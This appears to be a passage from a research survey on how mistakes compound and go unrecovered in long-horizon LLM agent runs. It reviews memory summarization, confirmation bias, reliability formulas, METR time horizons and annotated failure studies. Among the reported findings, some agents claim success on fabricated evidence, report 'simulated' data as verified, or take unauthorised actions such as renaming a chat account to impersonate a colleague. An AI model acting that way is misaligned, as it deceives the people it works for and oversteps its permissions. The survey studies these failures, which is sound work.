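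Even when the models were told that the attempt was wrong and warned not to copy it, their scores still dropped substantially on every test except MMLU, which relies more on knowledge than on reasoning. When the Nemotron models themselves concluded that the attempt was wrong, they recovered much of the loss and sometimes did better than when they started from scratch. GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal level even when it reached that conclusion.

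The loss would probably be smaller on easier work, because Cheng and colleagues kept only problems that the strong open models had sometimes solved and sometimes failed. This left only 10 problems in the smallest set. Correct attempts in the context generally helped. Training GPT-OSS-20B to start over after it found an error raised its score on that set from 17.5% to 40.6% when the context contained a failed attempt, but the model then made worse use of correct attempts. An agent has to rely on its earlier work to finish a long task, so a model that ignored its context would be of little use.

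Thinking models can ignore a hundred wrong totals but be misled by one wrong solution. The choice of models doesn't explain the difference, since both groups tested the Qwen3 family. A better explanation is what the context contained. A wrong total is a bare number, with no reasoning to imitate. The dictionary and the earlier words were still in the context, so a model could find the right total by easy arithmetic without using any earlier answer. Cheng and colleagues gave their models a whole argument and told them to study it, and the problems were too hard for the models to solve quickly on their own. Neither group varied these features one at a time, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

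The invented 8% partly resembles both cases. It is only a number, so later steps have no bad reasoning to copy. But they can't recompute it either, because the bank's files have no forecast for fund A. Even a thinking model that made no new mistakes would still pass it to the optimiser.

### How summaries and memory remove doubts

Long tasks produce more text than a context can hold, so the harness replaces older parts with a summary or stores selected facts in a separate memory, and both methods lose information. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "summarization drift" for the gradual loss of rare details as one summary replaces another. The harness usually keeps the conclusion and drops the working, and *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) calls the result brittle memory. The agent still has the answer but no longer has what it would need to correct it.

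Doubts are especially easy to lose. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) studied mem0 and LangMem, two products that extract facts from conversations for agents to use later. In one example, mem0 stored Alice's clearance as "admin" after a remark that a user had mentioned her promotion. Both products turned the tentative remark into a flat statement in every trial, while a store that kept the original wording never did.

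Kwon then gave five models different versions of the same false claim and asked them to approve or refuse Alice's requests for access. When the claim was a flat statement, all five wrongly granted 81% of the requests, and adding a forged reference to an official system made no difference. Adding "probably" lowered the rate to between 0% and 40%, depending on the model, and "recorded but never verified" lowered it to 1% or less. These were constructed scenarios, and the exact percentages depend on the mix of requests, but the differences are large. The models responded to how confidently the claim was worded, which is what the memory products had changed.

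A claim can also go out of date after the memory stores it. In Kwon's sessions, Alice had been an administrator but lost that status in a session the agent never saw. Relying on the stored facts, the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

In a related test, closer to the bank example, an agent approved or refused expenses against a remembered budget that was too high, and about two thirds of its decisions were wrong. Adding the label "unverified" cut the error rate to 6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made no difference with GPT-4o-mini. An instruction to distrust the memory stopped nearly all the wrong approvals. However, when Kwon tried the same instruction on the access task with a correct memory, the models referred every decision to someone else. They could tell good memories from bad only when they had a second, reliable record to compare with the memory.

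How a doubt is written affects whether it survives summarizing. In a follow-up, *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims in two versions, one giving the source and degree of certainty in labelled fields and the other giving the same information in brackets, and had a model compress both under tight limits. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the doubt in 30% of cases with fields and 14% with brackets, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 56% and 41%. Making the bracketed remark longer did not help. Haiku's figures suggest that even if the bank's assumption sheet had included a column for sources, a tight enough summary would usually have lost that information.

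Other tests had similar results. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites one in which programs that shorten an agent's context kept, on average, only 17% of the user's constraints. In another, the step that tidies an agent's memory kept claims but dropped the limits on how far to trust their sources, in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

### How an early plan narrows the search for evidence

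A mistake can also go uncorrected because the agent never looks for evidence against it. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of planning when some facts are missing. A conservative agent plans only as far as its observations allow, then looks again. An aggressive agent fills each gap with an assumed value and plans all the way to the goal, as the portfolio agent did.

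On tasks such as finding a coin in a set of unmapped rooms, both approaches usually succeeded about equally often. The aggressive agents generally made many more failed attempts, but when they had reliable statistics about the layout, they needed about 40% fewer calls to the model. They treated those statistics almost as facts, so they often planned as if a door that was only likely to exist was certain to be there. In these worlds the agent quickly discovers a wrong assumption, because it tries the door and gets an error message. The optimiser in the bank illustration accepts any forecast, so it never returns such an error.

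Models also tend to choose tests that their current guess would pass. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted a classic psychology experiment in which the player sees three numbers that obey a hidden rule, proposes further triples, and learns whether each one obeys it. A player who guesses "even numbers going up" and tries only even numbers going up will never find out that the rule is just "numbers going up". All 11 model set-ups proposed more triples that fitted their guess than triples that broke it. Thinking raised the success rate without reducing this bias. Prompts that encouraged the models to try opposites or consider a rival rule raised the thinking models' average success rate from 42% to 56%.

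A wrong answer suggested at the start can make a search agent less likely to find, open or use the evidence against it. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had ten models answer questions from small collections of fictional documents. In some trials, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell by 43.5 percentage points in these trials, mainly because its searches turned up the contrary documents far less often. Qwen3-Next usually found those documents but opened them less often. MiniMax M2.5 opened them in most trials but still gave the wrong answer in about 45% of the trials where it did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

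The wrong suggestion came from a user, so deference may explain some of the effect. When the models stated their own first guess instead, the effects were smaller and less consistent. But Xiao and Yu also tested the influence of earlier work by filling the agent's history with ten searches along a dead end. With no history, Qwen3-Next always switched to a productive line of search. It did so 87% of the time after an equally long but neutral history, and 23.5% of the time after the dead end. The effect was much weaker in seven other models, whose rates were 4 to 17 percentage points lower after the dead end than after the neutral history. MiniMax showed no effect.

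Running the agent again may not reveal that it settled too early. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran an agent ten times on each of 100 questions. It was right every time on 64 of them and wrong every time on 23. The agent behaved more consistently when the model's internal states at the fourth step were more similar across runs, but this similarity did not separate the correct runs from the confidently wrong ones.

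### Sound steps from a false premise

Most checks in an ordinary run only compare a step with its inputs, so the bank's plan passed them all. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes the same pattern in failed agent runs, where each action is reasonable by itself but the agent never goes back to test its earlier assumptions.

Later steps also change the form of the mistake. An invented return forecast becomes a portfolio weight, then a sentence in a memo, and someone reading that sentence can't see the forecast to check it. Singh and Pawar, in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed planted false facts through four agents that analyse company finances. GPT-4o detected 72% of them at the first stage but only 51% at the last, after they had passed through calculations and prose.

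*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the same process inside a single chain of reasoning. The researchers split a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems into short segments, and a stronger model, with human checks, marked the segments that introduced a fatal error. More than 85% of the errors began in the first 30% of the text. After the error, the model usually continued at length with plausible steps consistent with the false premise, a pattern the researchers call an "epistemic spiral". In 43.5% of the failed solutions, only one segment was marked invalid.

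Both figures need some care. A failed solution continues long after its error, which by itself makes the error's relative position earlier. A segment that follows correctly from an earlier mistake isn't marked as a new error, which tends to lower the count. The model was also tiny by current standards, with 1.5 billion parameters, and it solved problems without tools that might have exposed its mistakes.

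Many of these failures were still avoidable. When Zhu and colleagues had the model continue several times from the last valid segment of each failed solution, at least one continuation reached the correct answer in more than 20% of cases. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports that agents rarely recovered from an early error when they chose each action by how good it looked at that moment, but recovered consistently when they first worked out where their actions would lead. The small model's uncertainty about the next word also jumped where the errors in its solutions began, which was a sign of trouble even when the text read smoothly.

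## How quickly does the chance of success fall as a task gets longer?

The bank's agent took seven steps. If it had a 99% chance of getting each one right, and any mistake spoiled the plan, it would produce a sound plan about 93% of the time. Over 100 steps, it would succeed only 37% of the time.

These figures come from the simplest model of a long task. It assumes that every step has the same chance $p$ of being correct, that the steps are independent (so the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next), and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. The chance of getting two steps right is then $p \times p$, and the chance of getting $n$ steps right is

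$$P(n) = p^n$$

To find how long a task can be before the chance of success drops to some level $s$, set $p^n = s$ and take logarithms of both sides. This gives $n \ln p = \ln s$, so the length is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
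| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Sinha and colleagues, who give this formula in the paper on running totals, find it encouraging because raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times longer. That improvement looks trivial on a test of single steps, so they argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. The last column is less encouraging for a bank, because an agent with 99.9% accuracy at each step can take only ten steps before its overall reliability falls below 99%.

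### LeCun's argument and the replies to it

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Meta and New York University, used the same formula in a 2023 keynote to argue that language models have a basic flaw. He applied it to tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces one at a time. If each token has a chance $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. According to *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on the talk, he concluded that such models cannot be made factual. Instead, he proposed a system that predicts the results of its actions and searches for the actions that best meet a goal.

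Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes the systems people use. With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens, and with 0.1% it halves about every 700. Agents often write far more than that. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens and succeeds half the time would need an error rate of about seven in a million. That is possible, but it seems more likely that many bad tokens do no lasting harm.

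*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun conceded that the independence of errors is a strong assumption. In the same interview, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked whether training might pull a model back towards the truth.

The formula is too pessimistic if errors cluster in certain tasks. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 0.1% chance of error per step and the other half have a 1.9% chance. The average is 1%, but over 100 steps the agent succeeds 53% of the time instead of 37%, because it finishes most of the easy tasks.

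Miranda's other objection is that agents can recover from errors. For instance, when a program that checks mathematical proofs rejects an invalid step, the agent can go back and try another. Miranda proposes testing whether real results fit the $(1-e)^n$ curve better than a model in which a run can go wrong and then recover.

### What recovery changes

Suppose that a run on the right track goes wrong with chance $e$ at each step, and that a run off the track returns with chance $r$. Let $x_n$ be the chance of being on track after $n$ steps. There are two ways to be on track after the next step. Either the run was on track and stayed there, or it was off track and came back:

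$$x_{n+1} = (1-e)\,x_n + r\,(1-x_n)$$

If the run starts on track, so that $x_0 = 1$, the solution is

$$x_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

If $r = 0$, this reduces to $(1-e)^n$. If $r > 0$, the second term shrinks as the task gets longer, and the chance of being on track approaches $r/(e+r)$ instead of falling to zero. The chances for an error rate of 1% are as follows.

| Steps | No recovery | $r$ = 1% | $r$ = 5% |
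|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% | 83% |

Recovery has little effect on the chance of success over ten steps but largely determines it over a thousand. In the long run, the chance of success depends only on the ratio of $r$ to $e$, so doubling the chance of recovery helps as much as halving the error rate. With $r$ at 5%, either change would raise the long-run chance of success from 83% to 91%.

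After an irreversible action, such as the Lisbon agent's payment for its ticket, the recovery rate $r$ is zero for any mistake the action depended on. Suppose an agent with a 1% error rate and a 5% recovery rate takes one irreversible action halfway through a 100-step task, and the action is sound only if the run is on track at that point. The chance of success is 71%, compared with 83% without that action. With an irreversible action after every tenth step, it falls to 45%, not far above the 37% for an agent that never recovers.

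A mistake can also be permanent even when every action is reversible. Nothing the bank's agent read after step 2 was relevant to the invented 8%, so $r$ was effectively zero for that error from the start. The model's fixed $r$ is too high in other cases as well, because self-conditioning can make an agent less accurate once its context contains mistakes.

### Longer problems go wrong earlier

*seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) tests how accuracy falls as routes through a maze get longer. The model reads a list of facts about rooms, doors and keys and must write out the full sequence of moves, including any detour to fetch a key. An attempt succeeds only if the whole sequence matches the correct one. Most tests used a grid of 40 by 40 rooms with two keys, so the researchers could vary the length of the route without changing the size of the maze.

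The success rate fell roughly exponentially with the number of moves, as the simple model predicts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model in the main comparison, the rate dropped to 37% at about 86 moves, which corresponds to a constant accuracy of 98.8% per move. For Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, it dropped to 37% before the second move.

The position of the first error is evidence against a constant error rate. Ramezanali and colleagues found that a mistake at move 5 was substantially more likely in an 80-move problem than in a 20-move one, whereas it would be equally likely in both if each move carried a fixed risk. They suggest that the complexity of the whole problem affects the model's reasoning from the start, which might explain why splitting a long problem into smaller ones often helps.

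Most failures came from leaving out necessary moves, such as the detour for a key, and few from inventing rooms. Adding as many irrelevant facts as useful ones to the list cut Gemini's success rate on routes of 40 to 60 moves from over 70% to about 20%. An agent's context also fills with material that later steps don't need, so the number of steps is only part of what makes a long task hard.

The models in these tests had no tools and wrote their routes without trying any doors. An agent that tried a locked door would get an error message and could turn back, so the exponential fall in success may be steeper in these tests than in tasks that give feedback.

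### Human hours are not steps

The best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, not by the number of steps. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the human task length at which the agent's chance of success, estimated from a fitted curve, is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to the human's working time, not the agent's. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, for example by writing a program in one go.

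A human hour doesn't correspond to a fixed number of agent steps. A task also counts as long only if its parts depend on one another. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. Debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem, is closer to what METR means by a long task. An early mistake in this kind of task can also spoil more of the later work.

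### Ord's half-life, and why Ord gave it up

The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's results looked like radioactive decay. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human task time, given that it has not failed yet. The chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

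$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon, which acts as a half-life. This is the $p^n$ model with human minutes in place of steps. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula also predicts how much shorter a task must be for an agent to complete it more reliably. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

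Some of the evidence already conflicted with a constant half-life. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that supplied the data, put models' 80% horizons at roughly a fifth of their 50% horizons, while a constant half-life implies about a third. Human success also fell more slowly than a constant half-life implies. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but they actually completed more than 20% at that length. Ord suggested that humans might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the data might mix people of different ability.

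In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. Another researcher had fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard curve in the study of how long things last:

$$S(t) = e^{-(\lambda t)^k}$$

$\lambda$ sets the overall level of risk, and $k$ sets how the risk changes with time. If $k$ is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's original. If $k$ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. $k$ was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had a lower $\lambda$, but their $k$ had changed little.

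A falling hazard could mean that agents become less likely to make an error as they work through a task, or it could equally come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. In the earlier example with two kinds of task, most of the runs still free of error after 100 steps are on the easy kind, so the average risk falls even though it hasn't fallen on any single task. Ord raised this possibility in the original paper.

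METR's data suggest that the mix of easy and hard tasks matters a great deal. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task were a fair coin toss, all six runs would agree only about 3% of the time. Much of the fall in success with length must therefore come from tasks that an agent reliably fails, a pattern that neither a half-life nor $p^n$ describes.

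The time a task takes a human is also an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated this relation from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, although with a constant hazard a 30-minute task should offer 15 times as many chances to fail as a 2-minute one. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

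The choice of curve matters most when failures have serious consequences. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, whereas a Weibull curve with $k$ at 0.6 gives less than 40 seconds. The type of curve METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

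### METR's latest figures

Horizons have grown so fast that METR's task suite can no longer measure the longest ones reliably. The 2025 paper found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite then had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

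The horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. In March, METR (2026) reported that reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Estimates of how long people take on the tasks are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The pace of improvement is therefore much better established than the length of task any one model can handle.

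*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest results in November. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

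The gap may be larger in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of that difference may come from how the companies define and score a task. But METR also reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it, and a bank's investment plan has no automatic score when the committee approves it.

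## Where do mistakes begin in real runs, and do agents recover from them?

The simple model of recovery depends on $r$, the chance that an agent gets back on track after a mistake. We can't work out $r$ from final scores, so someone has to read real runs step by step. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for 2,518 runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. In 1,851 of them the agent worked in a Linux terminal, which they call computer use. In 565 it repaired real software, and in 102 it analysed biological data.

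### How often agents recovered

Human annotators marked a step as a mistake if it met three conditions:

- the agent committed to a decision or action, and did not merely read something
- the choice was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, without hindsight
- it led away from any path that could still solve the task

The first mistake is the earliest such step. Two people independently looked for it in each run, and a third settled their disagreements. An agent recovered if it still solved the task. The runs divide as follows.

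| | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one marked mistake | 343 | 779 |
| No marked mistake | 808 | 588 |

Agents recovered in about 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. In 38.5% of those runs, the agent never acknowledged in its later reasoning that anything had gone wrong. When it did, it was usually after an error message. Agents caught the mistake unprompted in only about one run in seven.

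Rahman and colleagues describe the 588 failures without a marked mistake (43% of all failures) as diffuse, meaning that they built up through several weak decisions and had no single turning point. The recovery rate excludes these failures and would drop to 20% if they were counted as mistakes without recovery.

The 30.5% also combines two very different rates. After a first mistake, agents still solved 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the terminal tasks. About three quarters of the runs with a mistake were terminal runs, which pulled the average toward the lower rate, and a different mix of tasks would have produced a different figure. Rahman and colleagues call the recovery results and the contrasts between domains "directional" because they come from smaller samples than the study's other results.

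Recovery looks more common if it only means undoing the error itself. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in desktop and web tasks, and agents corrected 725 of them (52%) without outside help. In one run, an agent looking for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognised the problem one step later and was back on the airline's site three steps after that. The correction rate ranged from 46% to 66% across three models on desktop tasks, and was 33% for GPT-5 on web tasks. An agent can correct an error and still fail the task for another reason.

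### Why software agents recovered more often

Software agents recovered from mistakes far more often than terminal agents, even though their reasoning showed no recognition of the mistake in 76% of cases. Terminal agents usually acknowledged their mistakes but didn't recover. Rahman and colleagues attribute this difference to feedback from the environment. In software repair, a failing test exposes a mistake even if the agent never suspected one, and a passing test confirms the repair. Terminal tasks provide less of this feedback. Both sets of runs used the same five models, so the choice of model can't explain the gap, but the tasks may differ in difficulty as well as feedback.

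Noticing a mistake made almost no difference to recovery on its own. In each of the two domains, recovery rates with and without an acknowledgement differed by at most 2 percentage points. Duan and colleagues likewise found that 172 of the 725 corrected errors went away without any sign that the agent had recognised them. In one example, an agent switches back and forth between two product pages, learns nothing new, and eventually buys the right product.

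An experiment in *PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of feedback better. Their method has an agent find the earliest step that went wrong and redo the plan from there. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 55.8% of shopping tasks with many constraints when it had to judge for itself which constraints its plan violated, and 98.3% when the benchmark's scoring program listed the unmet constraints without explaining how to meet them. The same feedback raised its score on travel plans from 89.3% to 96.2%. Zhang, Popa and colleagues treat the higher figures as an upper bound, because few real tasks come with a program that can check every constraint. A bank could easily write a program that rejects a 114% weight, but not one that checks an estimate of fund A's expected return against the true value.

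Newer models appear to recover more often, at least when the feedback is immediate. In *GTAGym* (2026), a set of tasks in a video game, OpenAI's Astra and Sol models were making progress again within ten decisions of their first error in 65.7% and 49.3% of cases, respectively. The other four models did so in 21.6% to 25.6% of cases. Most of these errors were in the direction, size or timing of a movement, and such errors are visible at once, for example when a car leaves the road.

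*LEAF* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, is closer to the bank's problem because the cause of the failure is hidden. Leading models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could carry out the repair once they knew the cause, but had trouble finding it. Agents also seldom rechecked a subgoal after marking it complete, even when a later movement had disturbed the finished work. The bank's agent treated its assumption sheet the same way.

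### Which mistakes start a failure

Rahman and colleagues had a model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, sort 6,967 mistakes from the software and terminal runs by kind. It also judged whether each was a new fault or a consequence of an earlier one. These are the results for five of the ten kinds:

| Kind of mistake | Share of all mistakes | Share of that kind that were new faults |
|---|---|---|
| Action, such as an invalid or repeated command | 45.1% | 35% |
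| Planning, such as a strategy that cannot work | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning, such as a false assumption | 10.8% | 69% |
| Tools and environment, such as a missing installation | 6.9% | 75% |
| Memory, such as a forgotten subgoal | 1.2% | 74% |

Invalid actions are the easiest problem to see in a log, but about two thirds of action mistakes were caused by something earlier in the run. An agent that misdiagnoses a bug makes one reasoning mistake, then perhaps a dozen edits that fail because the bug is elsewhere. Action mistakes are therefore the larger group in a simple count. Among first mistakes, however, reasoning and planning account for 46% and actions for 24%. Teaching the agent only to write valid commands would leave most of the original faults in place.

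The split between new faults and consequences is less certain than the human labels, because a second model agreed only moderately with the first. But the human labels alone show that mistakes cluster. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software runs and 5.3% in terminal runs. After a wrong step, those rates were 40.4% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues put the increases at 13.7 and 10.9 times, whereas the $p^n$ formula assumes no increase.

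They conclude that one wrong step makes the next much more likely to be wrong. That is probably true, but these rates don't prove it, because wrong steps would also cluster in runs where the task was too hard for the agent, even if none of them caused another. Correcting the first wrong step and rerunning the task would help separate the two explanations. The model's sorting of mistakes does support the causal explanation, since new faults fell from 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third.

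### How long a mistake stays hidden

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, measured the delay between a mistake and its first visible sign. They studied 1,794 runs on terminal tasks, of which 1,184 failed, from seven models in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked and finalised them for every failed run. They marked three points:

- the decisive error, which determined that the run would fail (median step 7)
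- lock-in, after which the agent never got back on track (about step 12)
- the first visible sign of trouble (about step 16)

The median failed run lasted 27 steps, but the time for a repair was usually short. The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step, and 39% of failed runs had no gap at all. In 239 runs, the gap was more than ten steps. Lock-in is judged after the run, and it means only that the agent did not recover, not that recovery was impossible.

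In one run, a GPT-5 agent had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into its folder. The command failed without printing anything. Moving to a folder normally prints nothing either, so the agent assumed it had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. At step 23 it tried to add the finished site to the repository and got the message that the folder was "not a git repository". Zhao and colleagues place lock-in at step 6, so the run appeared to be working for 17 steps after it had already failed.

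The agent's assumption about the folder was a false premise, the most common cause of decisive errors (30.7%). More broadly, 57.9% of decisive errors occurred even though the information needed to avoid them was available. Missing knowledge or skill caused 32.8%, and obstacles in the environment caused most of the rest.

After lock-in, only 18% of failed runs ended promptly. In another 24%, the agent mainly repaired the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence, usually at or after lock-in. An agent's confident final message is therefore weak evidence that its work is sound.

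In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs. However, agents responded to at least one signal before lock-in in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed ones. Part of this difference arises because in many failed runs the first signal came only after lock-in, so agents had no chance to respond earlier.

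The 71% seems to conflict with the results of Rahman and colleagues, who marked a mistake in only 23% of solved terminal runs. The most likely reason is that the two groups define mistakes differently. Zhao and colleagues count any problematic step, including one that the agent soon corrects, while Rahman and colleagues count only steps that lead away from every solution. A recovery rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a mistake.

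Both groups found that the median first or decisive mistake in terminal runs occurs at step 7, but these findings don't independently confirm each other because about 71% of Zhao and colleagues' runs come from a public collection that Rahman and colleagues also used.

Many failures never become visible in the run. Rahman and colleagues report that the final step looked correct in 71% of failed software runs and 88% of failed terminal runs. These figures include runs with no marked mistake, whose final step is correct by definition. Without those runs, the shares would be roughly 40% and 80%.

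### Evidence that agents did not use

Wang and colleagues look for evidence in the run that should have exposed the mistake. Their method records where an error enters, how it spreads, what contradicts it, and whether anyone responds. They demonstrate it on the agent that renamed its chat account "Alex Turner" and then waited for a reply from the real Alex.

They trace the error to the decision to rename the account, which the task did not authorise, and leave the detection and response entries empty. Of the 98 actions, only the renaming and the message to the wrong colleague changed anything outside the agent, and those two actions caused the damage. This run comes from a collection called TheAgentCompany and is not part of the main sample.

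The main sample consists of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the 88 runs from the Who&When collection, the error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible after a further 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the failures began with a wrong decision made on adequate information, and 26% began with a fabrication. The bank agent's invented 8% would count as a fabrication.

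In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure became visible. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the agent made the mistake. No agent acted on the evidence in 60 of the 68 runs (88%). In 41 of those, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

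An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the problem came back in another form.

That last result is partly due to how the runs were chosen. The sample included only failed runs, so any run in which the agent fixed the error and went on to succeed would have been left out. The 88% has the same limitation. It shows that agents often fail even when the evidence is available to them, but not how often they use such evidence and succeed.

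Another weakness is that a language model, Claude, did all the annotation, with a separate instance reading each run. The only check against human annotators that Wang and colleagues report is a comparison with existing labels for the Who&When runs, where the two sets of labels were within one step of each other in 59% of cases. The runs are also old, so the exact percentages may not hold for current systems. They come from public collections released in 2025, and many of the Who&When agents used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

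### First mistake, decisive step and visible symptom

Who&When contains 184 failed attempts by teams of agents to answer difficult questions. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built it to study failure attribution, the task of working out which agent and which step caused a failure. They define the decisive step by asking what would have happened without the mistake. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with a mistake at step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. For a failed run, the decisive step is

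$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

or the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. An earlier mistake that the agents repaired, or that never affected the answer, need not be decisive. The visible symptom can come much later than either.

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Who&When run in which the agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, one agent correctly retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent left out *Demon Slayer* and included the eleventh-place film instead. At step 19, the team answered five, but the correct count was six. The decisive step was step 16, and an investigator who started from the wrong answer would have to trace it back through the comparison to the table.

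Wang and colleagues found that the error began at the step humans had labelled decisive in 40 of 88 runs. In 37 runs it began earlier, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the false assumption that the agent acted on at the decisive step. In the other 11 it began later. In most of those, the agents had repaired the labelled error and then failed because of a different one.

People find these labels hard to assign too. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent about 84 hours on it and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. A log doesn't show what the agents would have done after a correction, so it can't establish whether the correction would have saved the run.

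Sometimes the symptom comes from outside the agents. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the lead agent and ended the run. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Wang and colleagues found that human annotators had blamed an agent other than the lead agent in 21 of the 25.

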